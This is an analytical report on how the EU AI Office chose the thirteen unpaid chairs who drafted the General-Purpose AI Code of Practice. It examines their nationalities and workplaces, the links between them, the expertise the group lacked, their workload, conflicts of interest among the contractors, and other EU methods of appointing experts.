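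A related concern is shared beliefs. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, a movement that stresses humanity's long-term wellbeing. A critic could make a similar complaint about the chairs who came from a small network of AI safety organisations. The reply is that few people outside the companies had studied these risks closely, that a shared opinion is not a financial interest, and that the thirteen also included two copyright scholars and a former politician.

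## Who the thirteen chairs were

The table shows the thirteen appointments by working group, following the Commission's list of 30 September 2024 on IEU Monitoring. The countries appear to be the chairs' nationalities.

| Working group | Name and rank | Country listed | Post in September 2024 | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency | Nuria Oliver, Co-Chair | Spain | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Human-centric AI |
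| 1, transparency | Rishi Bommasani, Vice-Chair | United States | Society Lead, Center for Research on Foundation Models, Stanford University | Societal impact of AI models |
| 1, copyright | Alexander Peukert, Co-Chair | Germany | Professor of law, Goethe University Frankfurt | Copyright law |
| 1, copyright | Céline Castets-Renard, Vice-Chair | France | Professor of law, University of Ottawa | Law of AI and digital technology |
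| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Chair | Austria | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | AI in science and medicine |
| 2, risk assessment | Marta Ziosi, Vice-Chair | Italy | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for advanced AI |
| 2, risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl, Vice-Chair | Germany | Independent systems designer | Building and evaluating AI systems |
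| 3, risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Chair | Canada | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila | Deep learning |
| 3, risk mitigation | Daniel Privitera, Vice-Chair | Italy and Germany | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin | AI policy |
| 3, risk mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar, Vice-Chair | Canada | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge | AI research and policy |
| 4, internal governance | Marietje Schaake, Chair | Netherlands | Fellow, Stanford University | Technology policy |
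| 4, internal governance | Markus Anderljung, Vice-Chair | Sweden | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | AI regulation |
| 4, internal governance | Anka Reuel, Vice-Chair | Germany | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University | Technical AI governance |

Other documents support some of these entries. Goethe University Frankfurt has a page on Peukert's work as co-chair, and *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) lists the same employers for Bommasani and Privitera. Anderljung's entry shows only a fellowship because the Commission did not name his main employer.

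### What each person brought

Oliver and Bommasani came to the transparency rules from AI research. Oliver has a doctorate in AI from MIT, had spent 25 years on human-centric AI (AI designed around people's needs), and co-founded ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Bommasani studied how general-purpose models affect society, and is the only chair whose biography in the announcement names those models as a research subject. The chapter they wrote for the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a form on which providers record facts about a model, such as the energy used to train it. Designing such a form requires knowing what developers can measure.

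The chairs' backgrounds fit their subject most closely in copyright. Peukert had worked on European and international copyright law for more than 25 years. He had sat on the copyright committee of GRUR, a German association for intellectual property, since 2004, and he chaired the European Copyright Society in 2023/24. Castets-Renard worked more broadly, on privacy, online platforms and AI as well as digital copyright. She also compared the law of different countries, which is useful for rules that mostly American companies would have to apply.

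In the group on risk assessment, the vice-chairs had more obvious qualifications than the chair, Samwald. Zacherl had helped to build the team at the UK AI Safety Institute that evaluates autonomous systems. Ziosi researched standards for frontier AI (the most capable models) and had earlier worked on algorithmic bias. Samwald studied how AI can speed up science and change medicine, and how to keep such systems safe and reliable. His biography lists no work specifically on assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

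Bengio was the best-known of the thirteen. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's large models. His group had to decide what developers can technically do to make such models safer. Privitera brought experience of leading the writing of a long text with many expert authors. Rajkumar had worked on AI as a researcher, as a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco, and as an adviser to the British technology secretary.

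Schaake was the only one of the thirteen who had been a legislator. She worked on trade, foreign affairs and technology during her ten years in the European Parliament, which she left before the Commission proposed the AI Act. She later joined the UN's advisory body on AI. Anderljung worked on AI regulation and on compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. He had also been a consultant at EY in Sweden. Reuel worked on technical AI governance, the search for technical tools that regulators and companies can use to oversee AI. In July 2024, the month the call opened, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) set out what the field still had to solve.

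### Nationality and place of work

Ten of the thirteen chairs were EU nationals: Oliver, Peukert, Castets-Renard, Samwald, Ziosi, Zacherl, Privitera, Schaake, Anderljung and Reuel. Bengio and Rajkumar were Canadian, and Bommasani was American. The ten came from seven of the 27 member states (Austria, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). Germany had the most, with three, or four if Privitera counts as German as well as Italian.

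By workplace the result is very different. Only Oliver in Alicante, Peukert in Frankfurt, Samwald in Vienna and Privitera in Berlin worked at institutions in the EU. Eight worked outside it:

- Bommasani, Schaake and Reuel at Stanford
- Castets-Renard in Ottawa and Bengio in Montréal
- Ziosi in Oxford and Rajkumar in Cambridge
- Anderljung, whose fellowship was at a think tank in Washington

Zacherl had no institution.

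So people can cite ten out of thirteen to defend the group as European, or four to attack it. Kroet described the appointees as experts from the EU, the US and Canada, which is correct by nationality, but a list by workplace would also include Britain.

Nationality matters to people who think EU citizens should write the rules they live under. Someone who worries about an expert's professional surroundings will care more about workplace, because it affects who the expert's colleagues are, which companies recruit the expert's students, and which country's policy debates the expert follows every day. The two figures can differ widely, as in the fourth working group, where all three members were EU nationals and none worked in the EU.

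Where the chairs worked is the better guide to these influences, but neither figure reliably indicates how well they knew EU institutions. Schaake worked in California but had spent a decade in the European Parliament. Samwald worked in Vienna, and his biography mentions no experience of EU law or policy. An office that wants this knowledge should ask candidates about it directly.

The appointments partly met Zenner and Kutterer's wish for both foreign experts and strong EU representation. The AI Office gave only three places to non-EU nationals, but it gained experience from abroad by appointing Europeans who had moved to Stanford, Oxford or Ottawa. It may not have planned this, since many European researchers in the field had left for universities in North America and Britain, and any strong list of European candidates would probably have included many of them.

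None of the chairs came from the thirteen countries that have joined the EU since 2004, which include all of its members in central and eastern Europe apart from Austria and the former East Germany. Those countries had seats on the AI Board, but none of their nationals helped write the code. There were also no chairs from Ireland, Belgium, Portugal, Greece or most of the Nordic region. Thirteen chairs could not represent all 27 member states, but three or four of them were German, and one of those posts could have gone to someone from an unrepresented country.

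By nationality and workplace, all the chairs come from Europe or North America. Experts from other regions were certainly available for international work on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists advisers from Brazil, Chile, China, India and Indonesia, among others. But governments nominated those advisers, whereas the chairs had to volunteer, and nobody outside the AI Office knows whether anyone from these countries applied. The missing member states are also a more serious gap, because the code was drawn up under an EU statute.

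### How the chairs differed from the vice-chairs

The next table divides each count by rank. Some of the classifications are matters of judgement. For example, the table counts Reuel under computer science because her doctorate was in that subject, although her research was about governance.

| | Chairs and co-chairs (5) | Vice-chairs (8) | All (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nationals | 4 | 6 | 10 |
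| Canadian or US nationals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| At an institution in the EU | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| At an institution outside the EU | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Women | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Computer science and AI | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Policy and governance | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Law | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Professors | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Doctoral candidates and postdoctoral researchers | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Employed at a university | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Employed at a research or policy institute | 1 | 2 | 3 |
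| No employer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The people in the top posts and the vice-chairs differed most in where they worked. Three of the five people in the top posts worked in the EU, compared with one of the eight vice-chairs, Privitera. The AI Office may have wanted people based in Europe to lead the groups, or it may have given the top posts to established academics and then looked more widely for vice-chairs. With numbers this small, one or two different appointments would have removed most of the gap.

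The chairs and vice-chairs differed almost as clearly in seniority. Among the chairs, Peukert, Samwald and Bengio were professors and Oliver ran a research foundation, while Schaake's standing came from politics. Among the vice-chairs, only Castets-Renard was a professor. Rajkumar and Reuel were still working on their doctorates, and Ziosi had recently finished hers.

The junior appointments are consistent with careful selection. Research on how to evaluate and govern general-purpose models was only a few years old in 2024, so a doctoral candidate could know as much about it as most professors. Rajkumar had already helped to found a government institute. Junior people may also have more time for detailed drafting. But a doctoral candidate may find it hard to contradict a famous professor, or a company that could later employ them. The AI Office reduced the first risk by giving every working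 group more than one vice-chair, so that nobody had to disagree with a chair alone.

The five women were Oliver, Castets-Renard, Ziosi, Schaake and Reuel. They held similar shares of both ranks, with two of the five chairs and three of the eight vice-chairs. They were less evenly spread across the working groups, with two of the four posts in the first, one of three in the second, none of the three in the third (on technical risk mitigation) and two of three in the fourth. The AI Office therefore seems to have looked for balance across the whole list and not within each group.

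Both lawyers worked on copyright, so none of the nine people responsible for systemic risk was a lawyer. Five came from computer science and AI, and four from policy and governance.

None of the thirteen chairs worked for a company, a trade union, a consumer organisation or a rightsholders' association. The independence criterion and the call's focus on academics and independent experts would have made most such appointments difficult. Several chairs, including Oliver, Zacherl, Rajkumar and Anderljung, had commercial experience, but nine were at universities, and the group had more everyday experience of research than of running a business under regulation.

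### Where their careers overlapped

Many of the thirteen had links to each other before the drafting began. The most important links came through the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that was backed by 30 countries, the UN and the EU. Bengio chaired it, Privitera was its lead writer, Bommasani was in the writing group for the interim edition, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel.

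| Link | People | Working groups |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Bengio, Privitera, Bommasani, Oliver | 1 and 3 |
| Stanford University | Bommasani, Schaake, Reuel | 1 and 4 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Rajkumar, Zacherl | 2 and 3 |
| Mila | Bengio, Rajkumar | 3 |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* | Reuel, Anderljung, Rajkumar, Bengio | 3 and 4 |

These links connect nine of the thirteen chairs in a single chain, which leaves out only Peukert, Castets-Renard, Samwald and Ziosi. But some of the links are weak. Stanford is a very large university, although Bommasani and Schaake were both attached to its Institute for Human-Centered AI. The paper by Reuel and colleagues has 33 authors, and co-authors on a paper that size may never have spoken to each other. The link through the UK institute is stronger, because Rajkumar co-founded it and Zacherl was there at the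 start.

The international report was written alongside the Code. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, between the Code's second and third drafts, when Bengio chaired both the report and one of the Code's working groups. The ties continued after that edition. In the November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists Privitera as an interim lead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) again lists Bommasani in the writing group, along with a core writer from Privitera's KIRA Center.

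The AI Office was also connected to the report through Juha Heikkilä, who represented the EU on the advisory panel listed in January 2025. There is no evidence that this influenced the selection, and the people who wrote the report were natural candidates for the Code in any case. But the office could have known some applicants' work better than it would from a CV. That would have helped it assess them on the ability criterion, but applicants from outside this circle would not have had the same benefit.

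**The case for overlap.** The chairs had to write their first draft quickly. People who have written together already know each other's habits and use terms in the same way, so they spend less time on definitions. Writing the international report was also good preparation because it required turning the views of many disagreeing experts into one text. It did not commit anyone to a form of regulation, since Bengio and colleagues state that the report and its panel endorse no particular policy or regulatory approach.

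The argument against choosing chairs who have spent years reading the same papers is that they tend to agree on which risks deserve attention and may not notice what they have left out. This matters most in the risk taxonomy. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to look for systemic risks in two ways. Each company must draw up its own list from broad types of risk and work out which of them its model poses. It must also assess a fixed set of specified risks, whatever its own analysis finds. The fixed set gives the drafters' opinions a lot of influence, because every signatory must assess the risks in it, while attention to any other risk depends on each company's own analysis.

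A public statement by the nine people who wrote that chapter is a small example of how shared experience can influence a group. It appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The nine urged the Commission to recruit technical staff as the UK institute had done, with headhunters, trips to California, higher pay and faster hiring. They did not mention that two of them, Rajkumar and Zacherl, had helped to set up the UK institute. The two were in a good position to give this advice, and it may well be right. But a reader who knew about the connection would want to hear from someone without one before accepting the UK institute as the model.

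Overlap between working groups probably did more good than harm, because it gave the groups a way to talk to each other. It is harder to defend in the third group, where Bengio had ties to both of his vice-chairs. Privitera was lead writer of the report Bengio chaired, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at the institute Bengio founded. Neither would necessarily defer to him, and people sometimes argue more freely with someone they know. Still, the AI Office could have reduced the problem with no downside by swapping one of them with a vice-chair from another group. Choosing Ziosi or Reuel for the swap would also have put a woman in the third group.

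### What expertise was missing

The clearest published criticism of the group's expertise comes from the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who complained about its legal and standards experience in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The biographies mostly support him on the law. The nine who wrote on systemic risk later said they had dealt with "challenging legal constraints", which suggests that the law took up a fair amount of their time.

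But Ebers's own examples make it doubtful that more lawyers would have kept the third draft from going further than the Act, which was his concern. One example was a duty on providers to obtain outside assessments of systemic risk. He also objected to two measures in the copyright section, which two law professors, Peukert and Castets-Renard, drafted. One measure covered content that other parties had collected with web crawlers, and the other covered models that produce infringing output. The professors dropped the first from the final text and kept a version of the second. They presumably knew how far the Act went and read it more broadly than Ebers did. A lawyer on the drafting team can warn colleagues of a legal risk, but the team may still decide to take it.

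Ebers is right about most of the group on standards. Ziosi is a partial exception because she has researched them, but her biography does not mention work on the committees that write them. That experience would have been useful, because a harmonised standard may one day replace the Code as the main way to show compliance.

Other gaps appear when the biographies are compared with the subjects in the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024). These gaps are inferences, since each biography is only a few lines long and may omit relevant work.

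- **Cybersecurity.** The third group had to cover protection of the model and of the hardware it runs on. None of its three members' biographies mentions security research. Schaake was at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, but she chaired a different group and her background was in policy.
- **Risk management inside companies.** This was the whole subject of the fourth group. None of its members appears to have run a risk, audit or compliance department. Anderljung's time as a consultant is the nearest thing to it.
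- **Harm to workers and consumers.** No one specialised in employment or consumer protection. Castets-Renard studied the effects of technology on human rights and equality, but the AI Office put her on copyright. Ziosi's earlier work on bias gave the risk assessment group some knowledge of discrimination.
- **Small European AI companies.** The Act calls for simpler rules for smaller providers. The only start-ups in the biographies are the ones in San Francisco where Rajkumar worked.

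Cybersecurity is probably the most serious of these gaps. The drafters had to decide how well a company must protect a model against theft, and Ebers's article, which is about law and procedure, does not discuss who would have the expertise to decide that.

The chairs could learn from the participants in the Plenary where those participants agreed. But on a disputed technical point, a company might say that a safeguard was impossible and a researcher that it was routine, and a chair without a background in the subject would struggle to tell who was right. The AI Office could have listed the topics in each group's remit before choosing anyone, then checked that at least one member of the group could judge each topic. Thirteen people cannot cover everything, but the list would have shown where a group needed outside advice.

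### The coordinating chair

The AI Office never gave any of the chairs the coordinating role it described in the call. Nobody has that title on the list of 30 September or on the front pages of the final Code. The Office has not explained why.

There are several possible reasons. The workload would have been heavy for an unpaid volunteer who already had a group to lead. Choosing one of the five would have placed that person above the others, and Bengio, the most famous, was neither an EU national nor based in the EU. Or the AI Office may have decided that it could do the job itself. By March 2025 the European Commission was listing "coordinating the discussions" as part of the office's role. If the office did take on the job, it gained more influence over the shape of the Code than the call had indicated, since a chair was meant to ensure coherence in cooperation with the office.

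The groups' work became more separate during the drafting. The chairs issued the first draft as a single document. By the third draft there were four: one with the shared opening and the list of commitments, and one each for transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission then published the final Code as "three separately authored chapters". The chapters open with the same statement of objectives but have little else in common. The transparency chapter is built around a form, the copyright chapter reads like a statute, and the safety chapter has diagrams and a glossary.

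Because the code was divided into chapters, xAI could sign only the one on safety and security. It therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. One person responsible for the whole text might have kept it undivided and made it harder for a company to sign only one part.

The missing coordinator is only part of the explanation. The Act puts the duties on copyright and on systemic risk in different articles, and they apply to different sets of companies. A coordinator could have given the chapters a common style but could not have changed that. The three groups on systemic risk merged their work into one chapter with nobody formally in charge. They had a strong reason to, because identifying a risk, reducing it and assigning responsibility for it are steps in one process. Copyright lawyers and safety researchers had much less need of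 each other's drafts.

### Who was there at the end

The front pages of the final Code list all thirteen people named in September 2024, with the same ranks. Oliver and Bommasani are on the transparency chapter, Peukert and Castets-Renard on copyright, and the other nine on safety and security. The European Commission also put the number of experts at thirteen when it published the text. There is no sign that anyone resigned or that the AI Office replaced anyone, though the front pages don't show how much each person contributed or whether someone was absent for a time.

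The chairs were formally divided into four groups of three or four, but two pairs and a team of nine ended up writing the chapters. The team of nine wrote the rules for the most capable models. Seven of its members were EU nationals, but only Samwald and Privitera had posts at institutions in the EU when the AI Office appointed them. The contrast between nationality and workplace is sharper in this team than among all thirteen chairs. Three of the nine were women.

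The chairs' outside roles could change while the membership stayed the same. In January 2025, Bengio's listed affiliations were the Université de Montréal and Mila. By November, four months after the Code was finished, they also included LawZero, an AI safety non-profit he had founded.

The call contained no procedure for replacing a chair who left. Each of the groups on systemic risk had two vice-chairs, so the AI Office could have promoted one of them. Peukert or Oliver would have been harder to replace, because each had only one vice-chair on their subject.

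## Unpaid work in a personal capacity

The European AI Office wrote in its call that chairs and vice-chairs "are not paid for performing their role and tasks". The role involved weekly work and some intensive periods until April 2025, and a contractor would provide logistical support. The AI Office offered no allowance for research assistants and no compensation to employers. It did not mention expenses, but these mattered less because the official meetings took place online.

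### What serving as an individual meant

Academics and independent experts took part in the drafting "as individuals rather than as representatives of their respective organisation". The AI Office put this rule in the part of the call on joining the Plenary and did not repeat it in the part on chairs. The rule almost certainly covered the chairs too, since the AI Office chose them from the same academics and experts. The terms of the chairs' job were spread across three sections of the call.

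The experts served in a personal capacity, so they could work independently of their employers. Peukert, for example, did not need his university's approval for a copyright measure, and the measure did not bind the university. He was personally responsible for the text.

Employers had no say over the drafts and could not send a colleague if their expert fell ill, but they did get publicity. ELLIS Alicante (2024) issued a press release on the day of the appointments to celebrate the Commission's choice of its director, Nuria Oliver. Goethe University Frankfurt titled its article on Peukert's role *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, giving the city some of the credit. Such publicity is one reason an employer might accept losing a senior person's time. It also shows that the separation between person and institution is partly a formality, especially for someone who runs the institution.

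Because the chairs served in a personal capacity, their appointments did not lapse when they changed jobs, but the Commission had no claim on their employers' staff or money if the work grew.

### How much work there was

None of the thirteen appears to have published how many hours they worked, but the volume of material gives some idea of the workload. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft. Most of the other submission counts in the table come from Mateus Carvalho's request on AsktheEU, which listed roughly how many documents the Commission held from each round.

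| Text | Written submissions beforehand | Main meetings beforehand | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | About 427, from the public consultation | First Plenary, provider workshop | Week of 4 November 2024 | 14 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 354 | Working groups, provider workshops, AI Board, Parliament | Not announced at the start | 19 December 2024 |
| Third draft | About 379 | Working groups, provider workshops, member states, summary Plenary | Week of 17 February 2025 | 11 March 2025 |
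| Final Code | About 265 | Working groups, provider workshops, summary Plenary, civil society workshop | April 2025 | 10 July 2025 |

These submissions add up to about 1,425, below the Commission's total of over 1,600. Reading 1,600 submissions at twenty minutes each would take one person more than 530 hours, or over thirteen full-time weeks. If the thirteen chairs had divided them equally, each would have needed about one week. Most chairs probably spent between one and thirteen weeks, because a submission on copyright was of little use to the people writing about cybersecurity.

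The chairs' workload was uneven. For the second and third drafts, participants could fill in a separate form for Working Group 2, on risk assessment, as well as the general one. Samwald, Ziosi and Zacherl therefore had about 257 forms on their own subject, plus any general feedback that concerned them.

The work also came in bursts. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which left the chairs about three weeks to produce the second. In that time they also presented their work to the AI Board and the European Parliament. In January, the working groups met on five consecutive days, and meetings with providers and member states followed over the next two weeks. The chairs had to lead the discussion at the provider workshops, which takes preparation. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), they would ask guiding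 questions, for instance about the companies' consultation responses.

### The meetings outside the official programme

The best evidence of a chair's extra work is Goethe University Frankfurt's public log of Peukert's meetings. It lists 34 meetings and talks between 8 November 2024 and 27 June 2025, in addition to the Plenary meetings and official workshops. At least nine were with companies that develop AI models, including OpenAI (twice), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Others were with news agencies, music publishers and the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland. Peukert attended nine of the 34 in person, in cities including Athens and Glasgow.

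Twelve of the entries fall in the six weeks from 16 January to 26 February 2025, when he and Castets-Renard were also revising the second draft. He averaged two of these meetings a week on top of a professor's normal duties.

Goethe University Frankfurt says that providers and other stakeholders asked for many of these meetings and that the AI Office encouraged them. It adds that the talks produced several useful clarifications, and that Peukert kept the log because of the risk of undue influence and damage to his reputation. No other chair seems to have published a similar list, so it is unclear whether his number of meetings was typical. Copyright was among the most disputed subjects, so he may have received more requests than most chairs.

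### From 30 weeks to 40

The chairs had at most about 30 weeks between the first Plenary and the April target. They needed just over 40, so they worked about a third longer than they had agreed to.

The chairs learned of the extension in stages. When the third draft came out three weeks late, the European Commission still expected the final text in May, and it announced that the chairs planned more workshops for civil society and downstream firms. By June the Commission was promising the Code only before 2 August. Nine entries in Peukert's log date from May and June, after the period for which the AI Office had asked candidates to be available.

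One day of work a week for 40 weeks is 40 days, and two days a week is 80. For the people who led a group, 80 is probably closer, but this is a guess based on the calendar, not a figure any chair has given.

### Who bore the cost

Employers bore most of the cost, since chairs who drew a salary or stipend from an institution presumably kept it while they worked on the Code. Zacherl had no employer to share the cost. The two doctoral candidates probably took the hours from their own research. It is not known whether any university reduced a chair's teaching, whether any chair charged time to a research grant, or how much help the chairs had from assistants.

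Grants matter for independence as well as accounting, so the AI Office could have asked candidates who would pay them while they did this work.

According to the European Commission, staff from its AI Office coordinated the discussions, documented the outcomes and took the minutes at provider workshops. The Commission also paid outside consultants to support the drafting.

### The contractors

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that the Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) under a 2022 framework contract. Such a contract lets the Commission order specific jobs from firms it has already selected.

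Neither the investigation nor its press coverage includes the contract's value. Carvalho asked the Commission for about eight documents: the contract, progress reports and a final report. The Commission has since sent him several sets of attachments, which may include the figure.

People who had dealt with the contractors told the investigators that the contractors managed relations with stakeholders, handled external communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments that would go into the drafting. The last task is the important one because whoever summarises several hundred comments decides which arguments a reader sees first, and unpaid chairs with full-time jobs had good reason to rely on summaries.

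The contractors' business ties were therefore a legitimate concern. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. The corporate members of CEPS included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and membership cost between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

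The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. They said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their complaint that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had excluded firms with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance".

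Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could still be a political problem. There is no evidence that anyone slanted a summary. Checking would require comparing the summaries with the original submissions.

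The Commission thus paid the firms that organised the comments, but not the experts who had to turn those comments into rules.

### Whether unpaid work made the chairs more independent

The AI Office did not explain why it offered no pay. One likely reason is independence, since chairs paid by the Commission would have some reason to keep it happy and would lose income if they resigned.

The Commission had a great deal of influence without paying anyone. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, the Commission's influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". The drafters coordinated each draft with the Commission's hierarchy before it was released, and in some cases received detailed feedback. A modest fee would have been a minor source of pressure by comparison. The chairs could still have threatened to resign, and a public resignation would have embarrassed the Commission, but all thirteen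 stayed.

Unpaid service did even less to separate the chairs from industry. Any fee would have come from the Commission, so withholding it did not remove a financial tie to a company. It could even have strengthened such ties, because someone who works one or two days a week for free has more need of paid consultancy elsewhere. The protection against that came from the call's ban on conflicting interests.

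But not paying the chairs had some value for appearances, because nobody could accuse them of writing what the Commission had paid them to write. It was probably quicker too. The AI Office had five weeks between the application deadline and the first Plenary, and agreeing contracts and fees with thirteen people in several countries would have taken some of that time.

### Who could afford to volunteer

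Unpaid work favours people whose employers can spare them, and the appointees fit that description. On its own, this is weak evidence that the lack of pay affected who was chosen, because the call was aimed at academics and the independence test excluded many people from business. Those two conditions would have produced a largely academic group even with generous pay.

The lack of pay may better explain the group's gaps in cybersecurity, corporate risk management and law. Many people with those skills work in private practice or consultancy and charge for their time. A security consultant who gave up 80 days would lose the income from those days, whereas a professor would still receive a salary. Without a list of applicants, it is impossible to say whether any such people applied, but pay would have removed an obvious reason not to.

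Another objection is that unpaid experts still depend on whoever pays their salaries. Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), a German group that represents authors and artists, complained that several chairs came from American research institutions with close links to AI providers, which it saw as contrary to the Code's European mandate. These links are hard to assess without the chairs' declarations of interests, and there is no public evidence that an employer influenced a draft. A daily fee would not have ended the chairs' dependence on their employers, because they would have kept their main jobs. Only full-time paid work for the Commission would have replaced their salaries, but it would have made them dependent on the Commission.

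### Whether volunteers caused the delay

An organisation can do little when volunteers miss a deadline, because it cannot withhold a fee and replacing them would take longer than waiting. The Code was almost ten weeks late, so this lack of leverage may be a serious weakness of the arrangement.

The available evidence suggests a different cause for the delay. Goethe University Frankfurt attributes it mainly to the drafters' need to coordinate with the AI Office and other Commission departments, including the one responsible for copyright. The university employs one of the drafters, so it has a reason to defend them. Still, its explanation is specific and fits with the chairs' continued work long after April. It does not fully account for the late third draft, which, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, reached participants without notice after nearly a month's delay.

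If the university is right, the more important problem is that the Commission did not have to pay the chairs more when the work took longer. When its departments were slow to comment, the chairs and their employers covered the additional weeks. A daily fee would have given the Commission a small financial reason to answer faster.

Lack of time can also affect what a text says. Thirteen people working part-time were negotiating with companies that had full-time policy staff. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. An overstretched drafter might be more willing to accept a ready-made argument, but there are other explanations. The Commission was under pressure to be lenient, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for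 technology, had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs may also have found the argument convincing.

### Other ways to pay for the work

A daily fee would have been affordable. If all thirteen had worked two days a week for 40 weeks, they would have worked 1,040 days. At, say, €500 a day, that would have come to €520,000, a small sum for rules that apply to some of the world's largest companies. A cap on paid days would limit any temptation to prolong the work, and chairs whose employers forbid outside income could decline the fee.

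Some of the money could instead go to the employer, to pay for a replacement teacher or extend a doctoral candidate's funding. This suits universities better than a personal fee because it gives the expert time, not just income. It wouldn't help someone like Zacherl, so the AI Office would have to offer both kinds of payment.

Paid secondment, in which an expert leaves their job for several months to work full-time on the text, would do the most to relieve the shortage of time. But it would put the drafters inside, or at least very close to, the institution they were meant to be independent of. Also, eight of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU, and few people in Bengio's position would leave their laboratory for most of a year. Seconding one or two vice-chairs in each group would be more practical, and they could do much of the detailed drafting while the chairs stayed part-time.

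The cheapest improvement would have been to fund a research assistant for each working group. The chairs would have chosen the assistants, who would have declared their interests on the same form and summarised the submissions in place of the consultants.

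## Other ways the EU has appointed outside experts

The EU has also used outside experts for three comparable jobs. For the code of practice on disinformation, the companies hired the expert themselves. For the code on labelling AI-generated content, the AI Office repeated most of its 2024 method. For the AI Act's scientific panel, the Commission had to follow binding rules, including national quotas.

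### The honest broker of the disinformation code

The major online platforms drafted the first disinformation code themselves in 2018, with no independent author. Espaliú Berdud describes it as essentially self-regulatory. When the Commission assessed the code in 2020, it found that platforms applied it unevenly across member states, and that the code lacked proper monitoring and commitments to give researchers access to data.

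In May 2021 the Commission published guidance on how to strengthen the code but left the rewriting to the signatories. Non-signatories could join the drafting if they were willing to consider signing. The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* lists messaging services, advertising exchanges and payment companies among the candidates.

Two outsiders facilitated the work: the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates, and Oreste Pollicino, a professor of constitutional law at Bocconi University. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the new code describes Pollicino as an "honest broker" and states that the signatories had contracted both him and the consultancy. In June 2022 he delivered the finished text to two commissioners on behalf of its 34 signatories, according to MediaLaws.

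Pollicino is presumably the academic chair Zenner and Kutterer had in mind when they called this experience a "blueprint" for the AI Office. The comparison is broadly fair, since both processes put a professor between the companies and the Commission. But Pollicino coordinated a negotiation among the organisations that would have to keep the promises, whereas the 2024 chairs wrote the text themselves and could include a measure that every provider opposed.

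The selection methods have even less in common. There is no sign that anyone advertised Pollicino's post, published criteria for it or asked candidates to declare their interests. He also had a contract with a group that included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Paying a mediator this way is normal in a commercial dispute, where each side can object if the mediator favours the other. In this case, the public had a strong interest in strict commitments but was not a party to the contract.

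Some signatories represented wider interests, including Reporters Without Borders and several fact-checking organisations. EU DisinfoLab (2022), a non-profit that studies disinformation, welcomed the new code and praised the civil society groups that had helped write it, but thought the process could have involved third-party experts better.

### The labelling code of 2025–26

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems, must label deepfakes and some published texts. On 4 September 2025 the AI Office called for people to help write a code on these duties. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave a deadline of 9 October, a week later than the original.

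The AI Office reused much of its 2024 method. Candidates for chair again had to be academics or independent experts, the office alone chose among them, and the work was unpaid. *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* (Werner, 2025) reports that the office again warned that it might publish the appointees' CVs and declarations of interest.

The Commission again waited until the day drafting began, 5 November, to announce the names of the six chairs and vice-chairs. The announcement came 27 days after the application deadline, compared with 36 days in 2024.

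The clearest new rule barred anyone from being both a participant and a chair or vice-chair. The 2024 call contained no such ban, so a chair could in principle submit comments as a participant and then decide, as a drafter, how much weight to give them. The new rule prevents this, but Werner describes it as applying to individuals. A chair's university or institute could still take part through a colleague, whose proposals the chair might find awkward to reject.

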